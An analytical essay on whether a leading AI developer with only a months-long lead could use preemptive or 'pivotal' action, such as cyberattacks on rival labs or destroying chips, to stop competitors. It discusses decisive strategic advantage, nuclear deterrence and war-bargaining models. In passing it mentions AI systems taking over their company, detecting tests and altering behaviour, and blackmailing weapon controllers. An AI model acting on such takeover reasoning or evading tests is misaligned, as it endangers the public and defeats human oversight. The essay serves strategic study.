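# Preemptive Action by an AI Leader That Lacks a Decisive Advantage

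## Leads, decisive advantage and the idea of a single decisive act

Preemptive action by an AI leader is an attempt by the company or state with the most capable AI to stop all competing projects before any of them catches up. Writers on AI risk have discussed the idea since the mid-2010s, usually assuming that the leader would by then be far stronger than everyone else. Several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) see some chance that the United States will get such systems well before other countries do. A leader in that position would have a reason to act against its competitors and might have the means to do so.

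A laboratory might be four months ahead of its nearest competitor, with a new system that finds holes in other people's software faster than any human team can close them. Its directors believe that within a year some less careful group will build a system nobody can control. They consider using their system to break into every other advanced AI project at once, corrupt the training runs and wreck the chips. A government could face the same choice and would have more ways to carry out the attack. If the attack disables every other project, it ends the danger from them for as long as the leader can stop them from rebuilding. If it disables only most of them, the survivors are a few months behind and have strong reason to retaliate.

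### Lead, takeoff and decisive advantage

The *leader* is the actor with the most capable AI, whether a company, a state or a coalition. A *rival* is any actor close enough behind to catch up or retaliate. The *lead* is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability.

It matters that a lead is measured in time rather than ideas. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once confused the two, then distinguished them in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). If every project keeps its discoveries secret and works faster the more discoveries it has, the leader's margin in discoveries grows while its margin in months stays fixed. Similarly, when two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the gap in time remains three seconds. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, its margin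 in ideas still grows slightly, but its margin in months shrinks sharply, because general progress brings the rival to the leader's old position sooner and sooner.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set most of this vocabulary, sorted takeoffs by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, gives the durations: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, decades or centuries for a slow one. Behind them stands a simple ratio:

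rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise steeply once the AI did most of the improving, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The guide's author found the argument unconvincing. For strategy, though, the length of a takeoff matters less than whether rivals and governments have time to respond. If they do, the takeoff counts as slow, even if it lasts only two or three years and Bostrom would have called it moderate.

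A *decisive strategic advantage* is, roughly, enough superiority to impose one's preferred outcome on everyone else and keep it, even against their full resistance. Bostrom defined it more briefly as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", so the advantage need not be purely technological. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of the chapter containing this definition, one reader offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men as an example. Others replied that disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to their technology.

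Patell and Guest take a more demanding definition from forthcoming work by Coates, in which a decisive advantage is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. A state that could defeat every other army this year but could not stop the losers from rebuilding might meet Bostrom's definition but would not meet Coates's. The leader must also bring the harm it expects from nuclear retaliation below a level it would regard as disastrous, and Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not achieve this. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less sure that deterrence will hold, and argues that a large AI lead could let one state disarm another. This disagreement is about large leads, and neither position gives much encouragement to a leader whose lead is small.

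An actor with a decisive advantage is able to take over the world, but it might not do so. As Kokotajlo points out in his review, it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or it might try and fail through bad luck.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

The term *pivotal act* comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. An article on Arbital, a website for technical explanations, set it out in 2015. The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) describes one person's recollection of hearing the term discussed only from 2020, and widely only after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. The post suggests that by then most people had probably picked up the phrase from context without reading the article.

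Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, which excludes actions that are merely useful. In one of the article's examples, an AI uploads fifty human researchers into computers and runs them ten thousand times faster than normal, giving them as long as they need to work out how to make AI safe. This would qualify because it would change the situation completely. A tool that advanced mathematics would not qualify, even though mathematics helps safety research, because it would be one input among many. The article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

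In arguments about strategy, the term usually means, more narrowly, one large action, typically by one actor using advanced AI, that aims to end the danger from all other AI projects. The usual example is "melt all the GPUs", in which a leader's AI builds tiny machines that find and destroy the world's graphics processors, the chips on which developers train AI. Yudkowsky does not recommend it. He uses it in *AGI Ruin* (2022) as a slight overestimate of how much power such an act would need, and adds that actually melting the GPUs would be needlessly hard to do safely. He also argues there that the act has to happen while the actors with human-level general AI are "few or one".

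People disagree about what "pivotal act" means. The 2022 post criticized writers for stretching the term to cover anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One reply was that a delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety. This matters for any attack on rivals' hardware. If an attacker destroyed every chip factory on Earth and other people rebuilt them a generation later, whether the attack was pivotal would depend on what somebody did in the meantime. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (Mayer, 2023) objected instead that many readers took the phrase to mean using advanced AI to take over the world.

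Another participant in the 2022 discussion wanted to drop the term because it pushes people towards heroic schemes. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of defence and stopping failures from spreading, not with one strong intervention. A defender of the term answered that AI is a new kind of event, and that no smooth process leads to a good outcome unless somebody takes major deliberate action. Each could be right about their own part of the problem, but nobody has authority over the whole AI race in the way an operator has authority over a power plant.

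In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed an alternative called a *pivotal process*, which reaches the same result through many steps by many people and institutions. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines much more secure computer networks with devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it in their own jurisdictions. Critch thought a pivotal process would be harder to coordinate but safer, partly because a laboratory that plans to act alone frightens the others into racing. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded gentle because it was vague, and asked what would happen to countries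 that refused to submit their computers for monitoring. The question is fair, because spreading the work over many institutions reduces the number of people who have to be coerced, but probably not to zero.

A more recent candidate is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to slow research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments and companies carried this out together, it would be a pivotal process and would also deliberately slow the takeoff.

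The two routes differ partly in *legitimacy*, which is whether others accept an actor's right to do what it does, regardless of its power to do it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines a project that could take over the world but instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects. The project would have the same capability as one that took over, but far more people would accept the result.

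### Preventive and preemptive action

*Preemptive action*, in strict usage, means striking first against an attack one believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was about to attack. *Preventive action* means using force or sabotage now because one expects the balance of power to worsen later. An American atomic attack on the Soviet Union in 1947, which some people urged at the time, would have been preventive, because the Soviet Union did not test its first atomic bomb until 1949.

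The essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb. A country that has the bomb, and knows that its enemy will have one next year, can either strike now or give up its advantage. If superintelligence confers the same kind of superiority, whoever gets it first will face the same pressure to act. The side that is behind will also face pressure, because a state that expects its enemy to get the bomb next year must either give in or try something desperate against the enemy's programme.

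By the strict test, most of what people call preemptive in AI strategy is preventive. The laboratory in the example faces no attack. Its directors are acting on a forecast about systems that do not yet exist and would be controlled by people who may not intend any harm. Calling this preemption makes the attacker's case look stronger than it is, because it implies that the attacker can point to an enemy's preparations rather than only to a prediction.

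The pressure to act comes from a *window*, a period in which an actor believes it can win with acceptable losses and after which it believes it cannot. This belief creates pressure even if it is wrong. The *commitment problem* makes it hard for the two sides to reach a bargain instead, because a side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength.

Patell and Guest consider the case where the United States is the rising side and its adversaries are deciding whether to strike. They give two reasons why American promises might not reassure those adversaries. First, good behaviour today is weak evidence of how the United States would behave under far weaker constraints, and a penalty that seems large now may seem trivial compared with what a decisive advantage would offer. Second, intentions can change, because officials leave office and those who stay may want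 more as more comes within reach. Patell and Guest still don't consider the problem hopeless, because adversaries will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, and a moderate amount of reassurance may be enough to keep them from war.

### Four combinations of lead and takeoff

Whether a lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. With a three-month lead, the leader would finish a week-long takeoff before its rival began. In a five-year takeoff, the same lead is only a twentieth of the whole period, and the two sides stay close in capability for nearly all of it.

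| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Large lead** | The leader is far beyond its rivals before they can respond | The leader may build up a decisive advantage, but in view of everyone else |
| **Small lead** | The outcome turns on whether the lead outlasts the takeoff | Rivals stay close and have time to respond |

A pivotal act presupposes a large lead and a fast takeoff, because the leader has to become strong enough to stop everyone else before anyone can stop it. A small lead with a fast takeoff can produce the same situation, but only if rivals have not started their own takeoff when the leader finishes. The leader may have no way to check this beforehand.

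The case of a large lead and a slow takeoff is more contested. In 2019 Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage, even if AI develops like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo reasoned that a thirty-year technological lead would have been enough during industrialization, so a lead of about four months to three years should be enough in the faster version. The opposing view is that other projects will always be only slightly weaker and that coalitions will form against the front-runner. In a later review, Kokotajlo dropped a central claim, that a project could easily keep such a lead for several years, because leads measured in time shrink as general progress speeds up. Kokotajlo still thought that if one company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several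 years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

With a small lead and a slow takeoff, the assumptions behind a pivotal act do not hold. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting in Grace's reading group, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing theirs without serious consequences. In 2026, the measurable leads between AI developers were a matter of months. A leader in this position may still believe it is running out of time to act and have a system able to do a great deal of damage, so it might attempt the act anyway.

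## Whether a lead of months can become a decisive advantage

A lead in AI lets an actor impose an outcome only if three premises hold. The lead has to last or grow. The leader has to turn better AI into usable power, such as weapons, cyberattacks or economic output, before its rivals catch up. That power then has to defeat every means of resistance, including nuclear weapons. These premises are not independent, because a very fast takeoff would make each of them more likely. If each has an even chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is therefore higher than one in eight.

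### Leads in late 2026

Leads among the top American companies now last days or weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists the two together at the top of the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model shared first place in October, with Google's best model and another of Anthropic's tied a little below them.

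According to Epoch AI, the longest lead was held by OpenAI's GPT-4 and lasted about a year after the model's release in March 2023. The second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

A company would also have trouble telling from this index whether it had a small lead. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 161, with an uncertainty range from 158 to 169. In May 2026, Epoch AI equated eight points with about four months of progress, so that range covers more than five months. Comparisons between models that took the same tests are probably more precise. Still, public scores are weak evidence that a company is six weeks ahead.

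The newest figure for the gap between the United States and China comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best of these with the best publicly released closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew although Kimi had not changed. The figure rises by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model and then drops, so it depends heavily on the date of the reading. It also measures how long ago the leader was where the rival is now, which equals the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level only if the rival advances as fast as the leader did.

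For a leader considering breaking into other projects, the gap in cybersecurity matters more than the gap in general capability, and most estimates put it higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of estimates, put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026 and the general gap at about four months in May. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged one of the two Chinese models, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

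The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which could be true on either side. The real American lead over China could therefore be longer or shorter than the measured one, but no measurement puts it at several years.

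### How a lead grows or shrinks

The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose for a moment that capability in general doubles at this rate for everyone. A leader that is L months ahead is then ahead by a ratio of

ratio = 2^(L / 3.6)

The ratio is about 1.8 for a three-month lead and about 10 for a twelve-month lead, and it stays the same as long as both sides grow equally fast. If progress speeds up, the effect on the ratio depends on which side speeds up. The table follows four cases for six months, each starting from a three-month lead. "Speeding up" means that the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to two.

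| Over the next six months | Ratio at the end | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 1.8 | 3 months |
| Both speed up at once | 1.8 | 1.7 months |
| The leader speeds up at once, the rival three months later | 2.8 | 3 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 4.5 | 7.8 months at the rival's pace |

If only the leader speeds up, it goes through three doublings while the rival goes through 1.7, and the ratio rises from 1.8 to about 4.5. A small lead can therefore become a much larger one within half a year. But if the rival finds the same method three months later, it follows the leader's path exactly and the lead is again three months.

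These ratios compare the lengths of the tasks that models complete 50% of the time, which METR measures by how long a skilled person would need. A model that can do two-week tasks isn't twice as strong, militarily or economically, as one that can do one-week tasks. The difference might matter very little, or it might matter enormously if some crucial job takes two weeks.

### The case that a small lead is enough

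In 2019, Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of months in a fast AI transition could give as much advantage as a lead of thirty years would have given during industrialization. He based this largely on military history. In the nineteenth century, for example, a fleet could go from the best in the world to obsolete within ten years.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests that no country got thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution because spies and emigrants had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. An AI company could keep its discoveries inside one organization, and would need to do so for only a few months or years. Being ahead would also help it attract investment and talented staff, gather more data from its users, and perhaps lobby for rules that hold back its competitors. But a company that refuses to sell its best products loses income and may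 fall behind competitors that sell theirs.

The error Kokotajlo later found corresponds to the case in the table where both sides speed up together, as they would if most progress were public. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. A commenter on the review replied that spying and leaking depend on people and may not speed up as much as the technology, which would make it easier to keep secrets for long enough. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would help enough.

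The argument therefore depends on where the acceleration comes from. If AI systems do most of the research and the leader keeps its best system to itself, the leader may speed up alone. That doesn't match the record so far. The general gap between open and closed models was about three months in October 2025, four in May 2026 and, on Raschka's somewhat different measure, three in December 2026. If progress sped up over that year, the front-runners' lead in capability may have grown even though their lead in time did not.

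Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expect the speed-up to become much larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws on their work to describe how AI could improve its own software, the quality of AI chips and the capacity to produce them, each improvement helping to bring about the next. The paper quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

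Feedback of this kind can do something that steady doubling can't. Suppose the growth rate itself rises in proportion to capability. Capability then follows the formula

capability = constant / (time remaining)

where the time remaining runs down to the date at which the formula gives infinity. A rival three months behind follows the same curve with three more months remaining. When the leader has a year to go, it is ahead by a ratio of 15 to 12, or 1.25. With three months to go the ratio is 2, with one month to go it is 4, and with a week to go it is about 14. The lead in time never changes, yet the leader pulls away without limit. Forethought has applied similar reasoning to whole economies, asking whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anybody. Patell and Guest mention the same possibility when they write that a small initial American lead might compound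 into a much larger one.

Real growth stops well short of infinity because chips, electricity and the time experiments take all limit it. Once the leader's growth slows, a rival on the same path reaches the same level three months later. The leader would have roughly that long to use its superiority, unless it stopped the rival in the meantime.

Recent forecasts make this fast version harder to dismiss. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines, and all the forecasters who contributed to the update now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both milestones fell within the same year, a three-month lead would be at least a quarter of the time between them. These forecasts may be wrong,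 but they make it unsafe to assume a slow takeoff.

### From capability to usable power

A lead in AI research doesn't automatically become a lead in anything else. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why. Even if an AI has a brilliant design for drone swarms, somebody still has to build factories, set up production and make thousands of small decisions, and then the armed forces have to reorganize around the new weapon. The people involved want different things, and each knows things the others don't. Better AI can help with parts of this, but it cannot remove the conflicts of interest, because they come from people's preferences.

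These delays affect the rival as well. If the leader designs the drone in January and the rival in April, and each then needs a year to produce it, the leader has the weapon three months before the rival. A rival with more factories could have it first. The leader gains a larger margin only if it can also manufacture faster, and a few months' lead in AI gives it little time to build that capacity.

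There is some evidence of a delay even in office work, which doesn't require building factories. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is little evidence about weapons, but it suggests that models with high benchmark scores are still some way from being able to take over a job.

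Cyberattacks are the main exception. Software can be both the product of the research and the weapon, so the leader can use it almost at once. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, produced attacks on the Firefox browser that succeed when a user clicks a single link. The model worked backwards from fixes that Firefox's developers publish before users receive them in an update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

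This evidence only partly supports the leader. GLM-5.3, the best open model in cybersecurity at the time, was six to seven months behind the best closed models but could already do real damage cheaply. A rival that survived a cyberattack by the leader would therefore probably be able to retaliate. Close competitors also tend to make similar discoveries at about the same time, so a leader that relies on one secret method of attack cannot be sure that nobody else has it. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

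A small lead can give a state an advantage in limited conflicts. Fearon cites Azerbaijan, which conquered Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it adopted drones early, and Ukraine, which used drones to hold off Russian advances. The first state to use AI for finding and hitting targets might similarly win some territory or stop an enemy from winning it. In one of Fearon's hypothetical cases, China uses better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Much depends on how long the other side takes to adapt. Such gains could be very important to the people living in the territory, but they fall far short of control over every rival.

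A company might also gain a decisive advantage by using a state's power instead of building its own. Kokotajlo's review describes a corporation that gains control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps dirty tricks, all improved by AI. In the version Kokotajlo considers most likely, the company's AI systems have already taken over the company. Christiano, who doubted that a company could gain a decisive advantage, agreed that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. The two views are compatible if a company can capture a major nation. But it would have to do so before its lead ran out, while competing companies had nearly the same tools and their own allies in government. Even if it succeeded, it would still have to overcome rivals with nuclear weapons, as any state would.

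### Nuclear weapons

Fearon's chapter is mostly about this problem. He uses the term artificial general intelligence broadly, to cover everything from current systems to superintelligence, and asks whether it could free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He does not assume that it could do everything the laws of physics permit. Under that assumption, he argues, no defence would be possible, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere at once. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

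Nuclear weapons changed war because a state can now destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States', yet its weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. By the same reasoning, an AI leader whose economy had grown enormously still couldn't safely invade a country that could destroy a few of its cities. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb until 1949, and even that did not give it unlimited power.

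To escape this, the leader needs either a strike that destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used or a defence that stops nearly all of them.

A disarming strike has to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers on roads, bombers that may be in the air and weapons stored deep underground, all at about the same time. AI could help to interpret sensor data, but the attack would still depend on a lot of hardware working as intended, and small chances of failure add up. If an attacker has to destroy 100 weapons and has an independent 99% chance against each, the probability of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The defender can lower these odds further by spreading decoys. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be impossible for any computer.

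An attacker might instead break into the networks that connect leaders to their weapons. Fearon expects the disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the networks. Defenders can disconnect more of these networks from the outside world. For messages that have to travel by radio, they can combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes.

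Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. An enemy can build missiles that change course unpredictably and add cheap decoys until the defender cannot track everything. It can load the targets before launch, leaving no later communication to intercept. If missiles stopped working altogether, it could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide them near ports. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Another suggestion is to put missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, out of reach of the enemy's submarine hunters, if AI makes submarines easy to find at sea.

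Neither the strike nor the defence allows a realistic test. An airline system can improve by running every day, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy that is trying to make it fail. The leader could run simulations, and AI might make them better, but it would have no real cases to check the results against. This may be Fearon's most important point for a leader thinking of acting alone, because even if the attack would work, the leader would have no good way to know it.

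According to Patell and Guest, Coates also has doubts about a decisive advantage because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold together. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, consider attacks on computer networks the most plausible way to prevent a nuclear response, since AI-guided strikes would not reach a command bunker 700 metres underground. They too stress that nobody can test such an attack on its real target. They add that a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes. Against an arsenal of 200 weapons, it would leave about ten, enough to destroy several cities.

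How much damage the leader considers disastrous depends partly on what it thinks will happen if it doesn't attack. A government that expects only to lose some influence would hardly risk one city, but directors convinced that a rival's AI will kill everyone might accept losses that any normal government would refuse. That belief lowers the technical standard the attack has to meet, but only in the leader's opinion. It makes the leader more dangerous without making the attack more likely to succeed.

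The opposing view is that AI will make hidden weapons visible. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could locate and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Pimpale's argument about disarmament through a large AI lead, described earlier, also supports this view. If finding weapons becomes much cheaper than hiding them, much of Fearon's case fails. He admits that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that stay as they are, and he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

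Timing is a weaker part of Fearon's case. Many of the countermeasures he relies on are cheap, but some are slow. Russia has been developing its Poseidon torpedo for many years. If the leader's AI improved enough within a few months to find most of the enemy's submarines, new torpedoes would come too late. Other measures, such as dispersing launchers, keeping bombers in the air and disconnecting networks, are much quicker, and a state that was already worried could take them before the leader was ready. The leader would also need time, because finding submarines takes sensors in the water as well as intelligence, and it would have to build and place them. The opposing view therefore requires the leader to get far ahead quickly and install the hardware without alarming anyone, so it offers little support to a leader whose rivals are three to seven months behind and watching.

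Nuclear weapons protect states, but they do not directly protect a company from a competitor in the same country. An American laboratory that wanted to disable only its American competitors would have to worry about the police, the courts and its own government, but not about nuclear retaliation. However, this would leave the Chinese projects running, and attacking those as well would mean attacking the industry of a nuclear-armed state.

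## The argument for striking before rivals catch up

A leader without a decisive advantage might still attack if it believed that waiting would be worse. Among people who fear extinction from AI, the case for acting early runs roughly as follows:

1. If somebody builds an AI far more capable than people and cannot control it, it could kill everyone, including people who had nothing to do with it.
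2. The necessary knowledge and chips keep spreading, so somebody will eventually build such an AI unless somebody else prevents it.
3. Laws, treaties and persuasion will not stop every project in time.
4. The first group with a powerful AI that it can control will be able to stop all other projects, but only until they catch up.
5. That group should therefore stop them while it can.

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in *AGI Ruin*. It supposes that five other projects will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can, and that weaker and weaker groups will follow. A careful project that builds only a weak, safe system therefore gains nothing, because a less careful one will later build a strong system. Bertrand Russell reasoned similarly about the atomic bomb in the 1940s, when he saw extinction and barbarism as the alternatives to a single world authority over major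 weapons.

Yudkowsky did not think any laboratory was close to having an AI it could trust with such a task. His later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone should stop. In issue 430 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark describes the book's approach as making a loud noise about a big risk in the hope of creating political will. This approach amounts to giving up on the careful first group and trying laws and treaties after all.

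In governments' version of the argument, the danger comes from who controls the AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at human level on a wide range of tasks, emerged from the competition between the United States and China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wants the American government to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that Stokes also wants the United States to start preparing drills. The proposal is for a leader that is only months ahead and fears losing its lead.

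### What a small lead does to the argument

The danger of extinction is disputed but hard to dismiss. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI experts mentioned earlier, 40% gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review whose author thought nobody could be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The argument for striking first requires only that the danger be substantial. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI that shares its designers' aims may not keep them if it has to compete with powerful systems that don't, so a leader that develops AI carefully might still be unsafe if its rivals do not.

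A small lead makes the claim about spreading knowledge more convincing. If open-weight models reach the level of the best closed ones within a few months, a dangerous capability probably won't stay in one place for long. But the leader also has little time to stop anybody, so a small lead is evidence both that action is urgent and that it will fail.

Without a decisive advantage, the hardest claim to defend is that the leader can stop everyone else. Rivals a few months behind can survive and respond. The leader also has to be confident that its AI is safe before giving it an enormous and unfamiliar task, and Yudkowsky himself argued that no weak system could carry out such a task. Testing takes time, and Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A laboratory with a four-month lead that spends three months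 on tests has one month left. If it skips the tests, it may become the careless group that the argument warns about.

When several laboratories are close together, the argument also applies to those behind the leader. If the leading laboratory's directors may attack the second laboratory because it might be careless, the second laboratory's directors may attack the leader for the same reason, and each side has reason to expect the other to try. Critch's reply that the leader need not act alone is more attractive in this situation than it would be if the leader were far ahead.

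### Why the two sides might not reach a bargain

A leader that wants a rival to stop could try to make a deal. War destroys things that both sides value, so some agreement should leave both better off than fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. Both would do better to avoid war and divide what they want roughly in proportion to their strength.

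In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to find such an agreement. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to lie about them. The other is the commitment problem. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a war, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger.

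In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack later. The problem arises even if each side knows exactly what the other wants.

In his model, two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period, forever. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stake from then on. The rival's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ from the next period onwards. The leader's cost of war is c, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, the stake's total value over all periods is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

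If the leader attacks at once, it can expect

war now = (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

If it waits, the most the rival can offer is the whole stake for one period, worth 1. After that, the stronger rival demands as much as it can without provoking a war. This leaves the leader exactly as well off as if it had fought in the next period, so

waiting = 1 + δ × [(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]

The leader attacks if war now is worth more than waiting, which simplifies to

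δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the leader is far ahead, and the rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.6. With δ = 0.9, the formula implies that war is worthwhile at any cost below 34, more than three times the whole stake. This threshold is too high because the formula allows the rival to demand more than the whole stake. If the rival can take at most the whole stake, the worst outcome of waiting is one good period followed by nothing, which is worth 1. Attacking at once is worth 8 − c, so it is worthwhile at any cost below 7. If the rival's chance rises only from 0.4 to 0.5, attacking is worthwhile at any cost below 5. If it rises from 0.45 to 0.5, attacking is never worthwhile, and would only break even if war had no cost.

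That last result depends heavily on δ, so it is less reassuring about small leads than it looks. A period in the model is the time the rival needs to catch up. If that is three months, δ = 0.9 means that the leader cares about a third less about next year than about today, which is very impatient for somebody worried about the future of humanity. With δ = 0.99, the stake is worth 100, and the shift from 0.45 to 0.5 justifies war at any cost below 54. The limit is so high because, once the rival has caught up, it keeps everything that peace saves. The leader then ends up as badly off as if it had fought, so waiting only postpones the cost of war.

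Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a condition that avoids this difficulty. It asks whether there is any promise the rising side could be trusted to keep that would be good enough to prevent war, and it measures the cost of war as the share d of the stake that fighting destroys. If the rival's chance of winning will rise by Δ, a very patient leader attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the leader gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys. For the same three shifts, the two conditions give these limits:

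| Rival's chance of winning | Fearon, δ = 0.9: attack pays if war costs | Powell: attack pays if war destroys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 now, 0.6 later | less than 7 out of 10 | less than 29% of the stake |
| 0.4 now, 0.5 later | less than 5 out of 10 | less than 9% |
| 0.45 now, 0.5 later | never | less than 5% |

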